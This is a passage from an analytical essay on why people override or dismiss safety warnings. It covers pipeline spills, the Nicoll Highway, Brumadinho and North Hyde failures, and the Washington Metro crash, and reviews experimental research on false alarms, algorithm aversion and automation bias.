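The best defence of the operators is that the software gave them the wrong location, placing the leak each time at "Mile 0", on the platform itself. Staff inspected the pumps, meters and pipework there, and the sea below, and found no oil. NTSB accepted that the false location contributed to the mistake, along with the water and the communication alarms. But the company's instruction applied wherever the leak seemed to be, and NTSB concluded that following it would have greatly reduced the spill.

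The operators also read too much into the inspections, which were good evidence against a leak on the platform but not against one elsewhere on the 17-mile line. The software estimated a leak's position from two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to Beta's own spill plan, it could locate a leak of more than 20% of the flow to within 5% of the distance between the meters. The error grew quickly for smaller leaks. An operator who knew this would have treated "Mile 0" as a rough estimate.

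These operators had no formal training on the leak-detection system and had never practised on a simulator. Amplify argued that the leak-detection course they hadn't taken was irrelevant to them because it was for people who maintained the software. Amplify may be right about the course, but that doesn't explain how the operators were supposed to learn what the alarms meant. The day operator recalled periodic spill drills, but the company could not show the federal pipeline regulator any record of an annual emergency-shutdown exercise in the previous five years.

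### Main Pass, Louisiana, 2023

The largest of the three spills began at about 19:00 on 15 November 2023, southeast of Venice, Louisiana. An underwater pipeline owned by Third Coast Infrastructure had moved, breaking the seal in a fitting, and about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil escaped. According to NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the control system's data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours, but the system did not alert anyone.

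The operator therefore didn't override an alarm, but he did see signs of trouble. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that he noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes into a shift that began at 18:00. The gauges showed less oil leaving the line than entering it, and by about 00:30 none was coming out. The NTSB says the shutdown was delayed because he wasn't sure the data were accurate.

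Some uncertainty was reasonable, since a meter that reads zero may be broken. But a faulty output meter would not by itself explain the change in pressure. Looking for oil on the water would have been hard that night, in a 41 mph wind with gusts of 48 mph. When operators can't check quickly, they realistically have to either stop or carry on without knowing whether there is a leak.

With no alarm to mark when a decision was needed, he had to notice a gradual change and judge for himself when it had gone too far. Third Coast has since added a leak alarm with a limit based on past flow patterns, and has reported that it is installing leak-detection software on the line. The pipelines at Marshall and San Pedro Bay had both, so these changes will help only if operators act on the alarm.

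### What an earlier stop would have saved

| | Marshall | San Pedro Bay | Main Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Innocent explanation** | Vapour gap in the line | Excess water, communication faults | Inaccurate data |
| **Evidence against it** | Pressure never recovered | Manual test found oil missing | Pressure and flow both changed |
| **Available check** | Call local emergency services | Isolate the line until daylight | Compare separate instruments |
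| **Oil released (gallons)** | 843,444 | About 24,700 | About 1.1 million |
| **Avoidable share** | 81% | Up to 94% | Perhaps half, even at 00:30 |

At Marshall the pumps were already stopping when the pipe burst, so leaving them off would have reduced the spill. The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken line, equal to 81% of the total spill. Some of the other 160,000 gallons might have stayed in the pipe if operators had isolated the break sooner. The valves they closed on Sunday evening left a 75-mile section connected to the break. Once they knew where the break was, they isolated a section less than 3 miles long.

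The San Pedro Bay figure comes from the regulator's estimate that about 34 of the 588 barrels had escaped five minutes after the first alarm. It is an upper limit, because oil keeps leaking for a time after a pump stops. The table's entry for Main Pass is based on the assumption that oil escaped at a steady rate for 11 hours. The true rate probably varied, but the operator noticed the first signs more than five hours before the flow out of the line reached zero.

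Stopping the San Pedro Bay line would have cost little compared with the spill, which caused an estimated $160 million of damage. The line normally carried about 2,300 barrels in 14 hours, worth $230,000 at an assumed $100 a barrel, and a shutdown would only have delayed that oil. If a prompt stop had avoided half of the damage, the stopping threshold would have been about 0.3%, close to the 0.4% in the invented pipeline example.

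An operator can't treat every alarm as a rupture, though. Enbridge's analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift on average in 2010. With two shifts a day, that is about 1,200 to 3,100 calls a year, nearly all presumably with harmless causes. The ten-minute rule was a compromise that gave staff time to find such a cause but limited the damage if they were wrong. At the average rate of loss during the two restarts, ten minutes of pumping would have spilled about 75,000 gallons, but the crew pumped for about an hour and a half.

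## What happened when warnings about tunnels, dams and substations were set aside?

The pipeline crews at Marshall and San Pedro Bay had minutes or hours to work out what an alarm meant. Soil, dams and electrical insulation often fail more slowly, so engineers may have days or even years to act on a bad reading. Engineers had some warning of this kind before a deep excavation collapsed in Singapore in 2004, and years of it before a transformer caught fire at London's North Hyde substation in 2025. How much usable warning they had before a mining dam failed near Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2019 is disputed. The warnings in these three cases came from gauges, movement sensors, inspections and, at North Hyde, a test of an oil sample, and none came from AI.

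### How trigger levels work

Engineers who monitor a structure usually decide beforehand which readings will require action. They often set more than one of these trigger levels. At a lower level, staff take readings more frequently and look for a cause, and at a higher one they stop work or clear the site. For an excavation, designers calculate how far they expect the supporting walls to bend at each stage of digging, and they can set the triggers as percentages of that prediction. If they expect 200 mm of movement at a certain depth, the lower trigger might be 140 mm and the higher one 200 mm.

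A reading of 220 mm could mean that the wall is close to failing, or that the ground is softer than the designers assumed and the wall is bending more but can still carry the load. To find out, engineers often do a back-analysis. They adjust the assumptions in their model until it reproduces the measured movement, then use the adjusted model to predict the remaining stages.

This is reasonable, because measurements from the real wall are better evidence than assumptions made before digging started. But a model can match the measured movement for the wrong reason. If the triggers depend on the prediction, a new prediction also moves them, so engineers who rely on a wrong back-analysis can disable their own warning. Suppose the back-analysis gives 300 mm. The lower trigger is now 210 mm and the higher one 300 mm, so the same 220 mm no longer requires anyone to stop work, although the wall hasn't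 changed.

### Nicoll Highway, Singapore, 2004

Builders were digging a deep trench in soft clay for Singapore's Circle Line, an underground railway. The trench had two concrete walls about 20 metres apart, with levels of steel struts between them to stop the clay from pushing them together, according to *Create*, an Australian engineering magazine. The struts pressed against walers, horizontal beams that spread the load along a wall. On 20 April 2004 the walls closed in and 80 metres of the excavation collapsed, leaving a crater about 100 metres across and up to 13 metres deep. KHL's *Four face jail following Nicoll collapse enquiry* reports that the crew had reached the ninth of ten levels, 30 metres down, and that a 100-metre section of the Nicoll Highway also collapsed.

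The builders had two main sets of measurements. Inclinometers, which measure tilt at different depths, showed how far the walls had bent, and gauges recorded the load in certain struts every hour. Tunnels & Tunnelling, a trade magazine, reports that the walls had generally bent more than predicted, and that engineers had raised the prediction after a back-analysis. On the evening of 17 April, after that day's wall measurements, the crew began digging out a layer of soil that had been strengthened with cement grout. By 13:00 on 20 April, the south wall had bent by more than 400 mm.

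The government's committee of inquiry concluded that the collapse "could have been prevented" and that people had not taken warnings of it seriously, according to Tunnels & Tunnelling's *Inquiry blasts lax site and design*. The warning signs included excessive bending of the walls, surging inclinometer readings, and buckled walers and stiffener plates, according to KHL.

An account published by World Construction Network is less critical of the people reading the instruments. Elsewhere on the same contract, the ground had moved by 200 to 400 mm below the level of the excavation, yet the builders had finished the work safely. The measured strut loads, taken at face value, were well within what the struts and their supports could carry. According to this account, the readings contained no early warning until 11:00 on the day of the collapse, when the load in the ninth-level struts dropped markedly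 and load increased elsewhere.

The comparison with the rest of the contract is a fair use of a base rate, and it shows that large movements didn't always lead to collapse. The collapse began where the ninth-level struts met the waler, and the inquiry found that the designers had made this connection too weak. Comparing a measured load with a calculated capacity can't reveal a mistake in the calculation. A buckled waler could have revealed the problem, because it was visible damage close to the part that failed, and no back-analysis of wall movement would explain it away. So World Construction Network may be right about the strut gauges, and the committee may also be right about the warnings as a whole.

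The 11:00 reading was also easy to misread because a falling load looks like good news. A trigger set at a maximum load would not respond to it either. Here the fall probably meant that the ninth-level connection was giving way and the other struts were taking over its share of the load. Tunnels & Tunnelling notes that the strut loads were not considered accurate, but that changes in them were a good indication of what was happening. Someone was still measuring the walls at 13:00, so there were at least two hours after the reading to clear the excavation, had anyone on site recognised what it meant.

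Create lists two erroneous back-analyses among the main factors the inquiry identified. Engineers who believed those analyses had misread the wall movements and did not think they were running a serious risk. The decision to keep digging is therefore a poor example of overriding the inclinometer readings. Anyone who knew about the buckled steel and carried on came closer to overriding a warning.

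### Brumadinho, Brazil, 2019

Mining companies often store tailings, the wet, finely ground waste from mining, behind a dam. Engineers monitor the water pressure inside such a dam with piezometers, because high pressure pushes the grains apart and weakens the material. Dam I, at an iron ore mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale, failed suddenly at about 12:28 on 25 January 2019 (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). The mudflow left 270 people dead or missing.

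Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine* reports that the dam had 94 piezometers, 46 of them automated. Whether their readings amounted to a warning depends partly on whether anyone could have trusted them. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) describes an audit in which the auditors found many inconsistencies in the data. Some records put the water above the surface of the dam, many were missing without explanation, and every attempt to correct the inconsistencies failed. Some readings were above the "attention level", but the auditors found these difficult to evaluate.

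Vale also had a warning from an internal report in October 2018 that did not depend on any single gauge. The report placed the dam in an "attention zone" and indicated that the company should apply all prevention and mitigation controls, according to Mining Technology, based on a document seen by Reuters.

The disputed readings came in the last week before the dam failed. Vale's *Independent report confirms decrease in Dam I water level*, a statement published after the disaster, cites a report by the firm IBPTech, according to which Vale learned on 21 January of measurements from 4 of the 46 automated piezometers. Reuters, citing Brazil's Globo TV, reported that emails sent two days later between Vale, its outside auditor TÜV SÜD and a third firm discussed discrepancies in data from automated instruments, and five other instruments that appeared not to be working. Going by the Reuters report,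 they were discussing a problem with the instruments, and the dam failed two days after the emails.

It was reasonable to suspect an instrument fault on a dam with such poor records. But separate faults are an unlikely explanation when several gauges give odd readings together. If each of 46 gauges independently had a 1% chance of being faulty at any given time, four or more would be faulty at once only about one time in 860. Either the gauges share a fault, for instance in the equipment that collects their data, or something has happened in the dam. Engineers can test for a shared fault by checking the equipment the gauges share and reading nearby gauges that don't use it. Dam I had 48 piezometers that were not automated.

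Vale denies that there was a warning to act on. It says the story of rising water levels, and of a siren that staff could have sounded before the breach, "does not hold up to the facts presented". It also cites inspections on 8 and 22 January that found no change in the dam. Vale had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The inspections are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an inspector can see cracks and seepage on the outside of a dam but not the water pressure inside it. Still, if the water level was falling, the four piezometers may have been wrong, in which case a siren based on their readings would have been right only by chance.

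A government agency, however, said that Vale had failed to report problems at the dam and that the collapse could have been averted, according to International Business Times' *Brazil's Vale Failed To Report Dam Defects That Could Have Avoided Tragedy*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Vale on the four gauges, because a regulator that hears about defects can order repairs or more monitoring without being able to predict a collapse. World Mine Tailings Failures describes some drains that lacked the siphons needed to keep air out and others whose siphons were installed upside down. Earlier audits had reported these defects, but nobody had corrected them.

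The dispute over precursors therefore involves two questions. One is whether anyone could have known that the dam would fail that week, as a decision to sound a siren would require. The other is whether Vale had enough evidence months earlier to treat the dam as dangerous, for example by keeping people out of the mud's likely path. Such precautions require much less precise evidence. The internal report of October 2018 and the uncorrected defects are relevant to this second question even if every automated gauge was broken.

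Satellite radar can detect small movements of a dam's surface. Tailings dams commonly settle over time, so movement alone doesn't show that one is about to fail. Movement is a usable warning only if it departs from the usual pattern clearly enough for someone to notice before the dam fails. A researcher who already knows which dam failed and when can find a change in old images more easily.

As at Marshall, unreliable readings were a poor reason for reassurance. If the engineers couldn't trust the gauges, they had lost one of their main ways of knowing whether the dam was safe. The sensible response was to be more cautious until they had repaired the gauges or found another way to check.

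### North Hyde, London, 2025

At the North Hyde substation, both the reading and the instruction that went with it were clear. Its transformers reduced the voltage of electricity from the national transmission network before it went to local networks. Electricity enters a transformer through insulated connections called bushings, and moisture inside a bushing can cause a short circuit.

In July 2018, National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owned the transformers, took oil samples from one transformer's bushings during routine maintenance. One sample had a category 1 moisture level, the highest in the company's guidance. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the guidance described such a reading as a sign of "an imminent fault" and called for a new bushing. The transformer was to stay out of service until staff had replaced the part or taken other measures to control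 the risk. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, carried out the review for the government and the energy regulator, Ofgem.

Somebody entered the reading in the company's online system, but nobody took the required action and the transformer went back into use. It caught fire on the night of 20 March 2025, more than six and a half years later. NESO concluded that moisture in the same bushing had most likely caused a short circuit, which ignited the oil. Because of the fire damage, the cause can't be established with much more certainty, but the other two high-voltage bushings showed no sign of the electrical damage found in this one.

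The company had several later chances to notice the mistake. In December 2020 it issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling but did not require anyone to review old results. It also planned basic maintenance on the transformer four times.

| Planned date | Why the work didn't happen |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | The company gave priority to higher-risk work elsewhere |
| 10 October 2022 | A neighbouring transformer developed a problem |
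| 2 September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant North Hyde had to stay in service |
| 19 May 2025 | The company moved it to November to make better use of its resources |

The last date planned for the maintenance would have been too late anyway. The first three postponements look sensible if the planners didn't know about the 2018 reading. The transformer scored 12.7 on the company's scale, which runs from 0 for a new transformer to 100 for one at the end of its life. Bushings don't count towards the score because they are replaceable. Basic maintenance didn't include sampling the bushing oil, although NESO thinks staff could have used the maintenance outage to do it.

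From December 2022, the company required extra checks every three months because it knew the work would be overdue by the following March. Staff looked for unusual heat and radio interference, which electrical faults can produce. The last surveys, in December 2024, raised no concerns, and the next were due three days after the fire. These checks could not detect moisture, though they might have found damage it had caused. The company could also have fitted equipment that monitors a transformer continuously, but North Hyde did not meet the company's criteria for this.

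The automatic protection disconnected the burning transformer in about 110 milliseconds, and a standby transformer took over with no loss of supply. But the standby was now on the same circuit as the transformer next to the fire. Fire damage led that transformer's protection to disconnect it 28 minutes later, and North Hyde lost all its supplies. The outage cut off 71,655 customers, including one of Heathrow Airport's three supply points, and the airport closed for most of the next day. NESO also mentions effects on roads, railways and Hillingdon Hospital.

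Heathrow's managers knew that losing one supply point could halt the airport while staff spent 10 to 12 hours rearranging its internal network. NESO, National Grid and the local network company all told the review that they hadn't known this. Anyone at National Grid who weighed an outage against the risk of waiting would therefore have left out one of the largest losses, making *L* too low and the stopping threshold too high.

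Nobody is known to have overridden this warning. NESO's account identifies no decision against acting on it. According to that account, the warning was recorded but no action followed, and controls failed to reveal the omission.

### What the regulator has concluded about North Hyde

Ofgem (2025) opened an enforcement investigation on 2 July 2025, the day it confirmed that NESO had traced the fire to a preventable technical fault. Ofgem's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* concerns whether the company broke its duty to maintain an efficient network or the licence condition requiring it to have adequate resources. The case was still open in March 2026, without findings. National Grid agreed that month to pay £20 million over a different substation, Harker in Cumbria (Ofgem, 2026).

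Ofgem also had National Grid commission an audit from DNV, an engineering consultancy, to find out whether North Hyde was an isolated case. *DNV Independent Asset Audit* (Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) examined records and equipment at 20 substations and found the company's maintenance broadly in line with good practice. Among the assets with the worst health indicators, it found no case in which human error had caused staff to miss necessary work. However, the North Hyde transformer's own score had been low, so a check of this kind might not have picked it out.

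The audit found problems similar to what had gone wrong at North Hyde. Staff had taken only 67 of 92 bushing oil samples on time (72.8%), compared with 93.8% of main tank samples. Cliteur and colleagues expected some difference, because sampling a bushing means switching the transformer off. They couldn't tell whether staff completed follow-up work on time after an inspection or test had revealed a problem, because National Grid set no deadlines for it. Replacing the North Hyde bushing would have been this kind of work. They add that the company is not unusual in this respect, so other networks may also lack such deadlines.

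In March 2026, Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) recommended that the company improve its bushing sampling, pursue postponed work more firmly and remove any ambiguity from its guidance on bushings. National Grid (2026) replied two days later that it had already clarified the guidance. It also promised regular reports on a new computer system for managing maintenance, including target dates for follow-up work. The passage NESO quotes from the 2018 guidance was already plain, though clearer wording may help in other cases. A deadline that somebody had to meet or formally extend would have addressed the failure more directly.

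### How slow warnings differ from control-room alarms

When a warning develops slowly, engineers have more time to check it and can use better checks than an operator at 02:40. They can take another oil sample, read a different gauge or ask an outsider to repeat a calculation. But the extra time helps only if they use it to test whether a harmless explanation is true. At Nicoll Highway, engineers used some of that time for back-analyses that made the movement seem less alarming.

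A slow warning also passes through more people. In a control room, the person who sees the alarm can usually stop the pump. With a bad oil sample, one person may record the result, another judge how serious it is, a third order the repair and a fourth arrange the outage. If five people in a row must each pass a warning on, and each does so 95% of the time, it gets through only 77% of the time. More people can make a system safer if each independently checks the original reading. North Hyde's later maintenance dates did not provide such checks, because nobody was assigned to look up the 2018 result on those dates.

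Postponing action is easier too, partly because it doesn't feel like refusing. A planner who moves a repair from October to the following year still intends to do it. The planner should therefore make a different comparison from a pipeline operator. If the repair has to happen sooner or later, waiting saves only the difference between the cost of doing it now and the cost of doing it later. Suppose a replacement costs £500,000, waiting a month for a planned outage would save £100,000, and a failure would cost £20 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure during the month is below 0.5%. A planner who wrongly counted the whole £500,000 as saved would accept a risk of up to 2.5%.

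Small monthly risks also add up. If a part has a 1% chance of failing each month, a planner who looks one month ahead sees a 99% chance that nothing will happen. Over the 80 months between the North Hyde sample and the fire, the same monthly risk would give a 55% chance of failure. Each uneventful month makes the original warning look more like a false alarm, and sometimes it is one. A long period without trouble is evidence that a fault was not "imminent", but it is weak evidence that the part is safe when damage accumulates, as it can inside a damp bushing.

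## Why do people dismiss warnings that prove right?

People who dismiss a correct warning have often seen many similar warnings turn out to be false. They may also have a harmless explanation for the warning, be expected to keep up with their work, or distrust a machine they have seen make mistakes. Real accidents usually involve several of these causes, so experiments help separate them. The experimental evidence is strongest for the effect of false alarms.

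### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly to an alarm, or not at all, after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

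Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 30% are true, a person who responds to a random 30% makes the right decision 58% of the time, while a person who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Matching is much worse when a miss does serious damage. Only 8.7% of the invented leak detector's alarms were true, so an operator who matched that rate would override about 91% of the alarms for real leaks.

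*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty, and between 10% and 90% of its warnings were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the alarms. By the second half, students in the group where 10% of alarms were true responded to about 16% of them, while those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all.

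Individual students responded in different ways, even though these averages look like probability matching. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 3 responded to nearly every one, and 16 fell in between. In a control room where half the alarms get a response, some operators might likewise always respond and others never.

Ignoring most alarms was also a sensible choice for many of these students. They lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so stopping made sense only when the chance of a real problem was above 50%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people stop responding to unreliable alarms, but not that this is a mistake.

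### Air traffic controllers

Field data from air traffic control show less of a cry-wolf effect than the laboratory results might suggest. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers at five US facilities that two aircraft may come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later. Controllers had often begun to deal with the conflict before the alert appeared.

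The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. The results may also differ from those in the laboratory because controllers watch the aircraft on radar anyway, so they don't have to judge an alert by its track record alone.

Other counts of unwanted alerts are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were a nuisance. The estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they can't be used to test whether controllers ignore true alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false. Controllers there would see a true alert about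 twice a year. The reassuring result came from facilities where about half the alerts were true, and it may not hold where true alerts are this rare.

### Washington Metro, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stationary one, killing nine people, including the moving train's driver. Metro's track was divided into about 3,000 circuits that detected trains electrically, and an automatic system used them to keep trains apart. After workers replaced a part on 17 June, one circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Five days later, a train stopped with its whole length inside that circuit. The automatic system treated the track as empty and signalled the next train to go at 55 mph.

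Software in the control room raised an alarm when a circuit's reading didn't fit the movement of trains around it. According to the NTSB, it raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that reported a train where there was none, and 3,000 for circuits that reported empty track where there was a train. Together, that is one alarm every 76 seconds across the network. The faulty circuit had been setting off some of these alarms for five days.

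The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. This is an inference, since nobody had measured how they responded when alarms were rarer. The controllers had other reasons not to act. It was unclear what they were supposed to do about these alarms, and the software deleted any that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds. The display also gave information too slowly to warn of an imminent collision. Investigators did not think the controllers could have foreseen the accident, and the controllers did not override a collision warning.

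Metro itself had classed the alarms as minor, though, because there were so many, and this allowed the software to delete them. About 100 circuits, some 3% of the network's total, accounted for most alarms of both kinds, so repairing those circuits would have made the remaining alarms much easier to notice.

### A harmless explanation

A harmless explanation is most misleading when it predicts the same evidence as the danger. At San Pedro Bay, a leak and a software fault could each have set off an alarm after every restart. If both made an alarm equally likely, the eight alarms did not change the odds of a leak versus a fault. But someone who already believes in the fault sees each alarm as another example of it. Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other can help decide between them, such as the pressure that never recovered at Marshall.

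The drivers in the Metro collision had harmless explanations too. The driver of the stationary train had lost his speed signal and assumed that a train just ahead was the cause. There was indeed a train ahead. The driver behind him stopped briefly and told her passengers that there was a train in front, although she couldn't have seen it then. When her train started again, she would naturally have assumed that the other one had moved. The NTSB did not criticise either assumption. Both were usually correct, so a driver who questioned them each time would have made many needless checks.

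Metro's software had a similar assumption built in. Faulty circuits made it display "ghost" trains that did not exist, and it created and deleted more than 1,000 of these a week. To clear them, it removed any train from the display, without an alarm, after 30 seconds with no sign of it. A real train on a circuit that couldn't detect it might be removed in the same way.

Engineers had also seen the electrical fault before. The circuits' manufacturer knew that some produced unwanted signals but considered these harmless, because they had never been known to affect train detection. Yet two pairs of trains had nearly collided near Rosslyn station in 2005 after a circuit there failed to detect a train, and records of the problem on that circuit went back to 1988. But we can't tell from these cases, or from other published accidents, how often the same explanation had been right.

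### Pressure to keep working

Ignoring an alarm brings an immediate benefit, because the person can get on with something else. The students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues also had to order supplies for the plant, and those with the least reliable alarms placed more correct orders than those whose alarms were usually true. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) similarly found that as a traffic alert produced more false warnings, student pilots complied with it less and did better at a simulated flying task.

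A heavier workload can bring back the cry-wolf effect even when people can check whether an alarm is true. In another of the plant experiments, students could look up the true state of a container, and nobody in the group where 10% of alarms were true ignored almost all the alarms. When the researchers added a third task, three of the 12 students in the equivalent group ignored almost all of theirs.

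Workload in a laboratory is only a rough stand-in for pressure from an employer. The evidence on employer pressure comes mostly from accident investigations. Metro's managers gave low priority to faults in the train control system, and the NTSB thought this had probably influenced how technicians, controllers and drivers dealt with these faults.

People also grow used to breaking a safety rule when nothing bad happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Before the Marshall pipeline spill, staff had used the draft restart procedure once without harm. Such experience is weak evidence of safety, because a shortcut that causes an accident one time in 200 has about a 90% chance of causing none in its first 20 uses.

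People sometimes depart from a rule because they don't know about it, not because they have become comfortable with breaking it. After the Rosslyn incidents, Metro told technicians to test the middle of each circuit, which would have exposed the fault in 2009. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports that none of the five technicians and one supervisor interviewed knew about that instruction.

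### Loss of trust in algorithms

Algorithm aversion means giving up on an algorithm sooner than on a person who makes the same mistakes. It is narrower than losing confidence in a device that is often wrong, which is ordinary learning. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the person.

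Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible, because participants in the later work had generally not seen the algorithm fail. The preference was also weaker when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and among those with forecasting expertise. Experienced operators have usually seen their alarms fail and are comparing them with their own judgement, so they are probably closer to aversion, though these studies tested forecasts rather than control-room alarms.

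Dietvorst and his co-authors (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is harder to apply to a warning that requires a yes-or-no decision, although letting a pipeline operator lower the pressure instead of stopping the flow is similar to adjusting a forecast.

People who seem averse to automation may also be acting out of self-interest. The driver of the stationary Metro train regularly drove manually, against the rules, because he didn't trust the automatic system to stop at the right place on the platform. The NTSB suggested that he worried more about being disciplined for stopping in the wrong place than for driving manually. Because he was driving manually, he entered the faulty section at about 25 mph when the system would have allowed 45, so his train stopped entirely inside it. He couldn't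 have foreseen this, and a train under automatic control could have stopped there too in heavy traffic.

### The opposite error

Automation bias, or checking automated advice too little, includes trusting a system when it gives no warning. In the experiment with three tasks, one group worked with an alarm whose green light was wrong 28% of the time. The group could check any container but checked only about 30% of those with a green light.

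Measures that make operators less likely to dismiss true alarms can make them more likely to miss problems the system doesn't detect, and vice versa. If a company raises the threshold at which its leak alarm sounds, there are fewer false alarms, so operators respond more readily. But the system also misses more leaks, and operators who have come to trust it are less likely to check the gauges while it is quiet. Training that emphasizes the system's failures might get them to check more often, but it could also make them quicker to dismiss a true alarm.

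More trustworthy alarms can lead to worse decisions. Manzey and colleagues let students check whether alarms were true. When only 10% were true, students checked nearly every one and so made the right decision on 98% of them. When 70% were true, students acted on more of them without checking and made the right decision on 82%. A pipeline company would still prefer the more reliable alarm, since a false alarm wastes time even when somebody catches it, but it can't assume that operators will keep checking as carefully once the alarm improves.

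### Remedies in alarm design

Reducing false alarms is the obvious remedy, and the experiments partly support it, since people respond more to alarms that are usually true. But the researchers varied how common faults were and left the detector unchanged, so they did not test the effect of raising the limit that triggers an alarm. Whether ranking alarms by importance helps also depends on how it is done. Metro ranked its circuit alarms by how much of a nuisance they were, so a dangerous fault received the same low rank as thousands of trivial ones.

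A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "possible leak" and "probable leak", instead of just on and off. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that earlier research found three-level alarms could reduce the performance problems of on-off alarms. The invented leak detector illustrates why. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95 were true. Suppose a graded version labelled 100 of them "probable", of which 80 were real leaks, and the other 994 "possible", of which 15 were real. With the costs used earlier, an operator should stop at once for a "probable" leak and make a quick check for a "possible" one, which has a 1.5% chance of being real. But operators may learn to ignore "possible" alarms, and so miss 15 of the 95 leaks.

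Giving people access to the underlying data had the largest effect on whether they ignored alarms in the plant experiments. Of the 32 students who could check the data and whose alarms were true 30% of the time or less, only two were ignoring more than half of their alarms by the end. Making a check take about 14 seconds instead of 8 changed little. But checking took time from other work. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check placed about 19% fewer orders than those in the earlier experiment who couldn't. The check was also always right, which is rare in a control room. The crew at Marshall could see the pressure readings but explained them away.

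Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when nobody can check it and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, as airline pilots must with collision-avoidance warnings. After the Metro crash, the NTSB asked for real-time alerts that would lead staff to stop or slow trains as soon as a track circuit failed to detect one. It has since closed that recommendation, according to METRO Magazine. With clear orders, staff don't have to decide for themselves what an alarm requires, the way Metro's controllers had to. But people may still disobey, as the restarts at San Pedro Bay showed.

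## How often is the person right to override?

Accident reports can't show how often operators are right to override a warning, because an override that turns out well leaves no accident to investigate. This is selection bias, meaning that the way cases are collected makes them unrepresentative.

The figures from Marshall give a rough idea of how many correct overrides are missing. Enbridge's leak analysts took at least about 1,200 calls a year, and presumably almost none involved a real leak. If operators kept pumping after even a third of those calls, they made at least about 400 correct overrides a year. The one-third share is a guess, but the disastrous restart would be typical only if the true share were far lower.

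Even a complete count wouldn't show whether operators had judged well. An operator who ignored every alarm from the hypothetical leak detector would be right 91% of the time, yet would lose far more money than one who always stopped. A better test is whether overrides improve results compared with following the system every time. Researchers have run versions of this test on merchants at a car-parts retailer, hiring managers and judges who set bail, all of whom make enough decisions for the comparison.

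### Warnings that people heeded

Accident reports also leave out disasters that hurt nobody because people acted in time. One happened in 2013 at the Bingham Canyon copper mine near Salt Lake City. *Inside Bingham Canyon, N. American mining's largest, most successful landslide* (Kosich, 2013) reports that the mine first detected movement in the pit wall in early February and tracked it with radar, prisms and other sensors. By 10 April the wall was moving 2 inches a day, and the mine evacuated everyone from the area around and below the slope. The wall gave way at 21:30 that evening. *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data* (Pankow, Moore and colleagues) reports that it fell in two collapses about an hour and a half apart, and that this was probably the largest non-volcanic landslide in North America in modern times.

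The forecast was good enough to save lives but not to prevent most of the other losses. Kosich reports that the mine had not anticipated how large the slide would be or how far it would travel. According to High Country News, the rock damaged giant trucks and diggers. The landslide researcher Dave Petley (2014), in *New paper review*, put the total cost at about $1 billion.

In November 2025, officials closed the new Hongqi Bridge in Sichuan, China, the day before part of it collapsed. Eos, a geoscience magazine, cites reports that people noticed cracks in the slope and the structures on 9 November, that the road closed on 10 November and that the rockslide came on 11 November. ENR (2025), an engineering magazine, dates both the closure and the collapse a day earlier. The Nightly's *Hongqui bridge partially collapses months after opening in Sichuan, China*, based on a Reuters report, says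 police closed the 758-metre bridge after cracks appeared on nearby slopes and roads and the mountainside shifted. Local authorities reported no casualties.

It is unclear whether an automated system gave this warning. International Campaign for Tibet's *Beyond the Bridge* (2025) claims that real-time monitoring detected the unstable slope 24 hours ahead. Probe International (2025), another advocacy group, gives much of the credit to people who reported cracks in the bridge deck. If officials closed the bridge because of those reports, they heeded a warning from people, and the case isn't evidence about how people treat automated advice.

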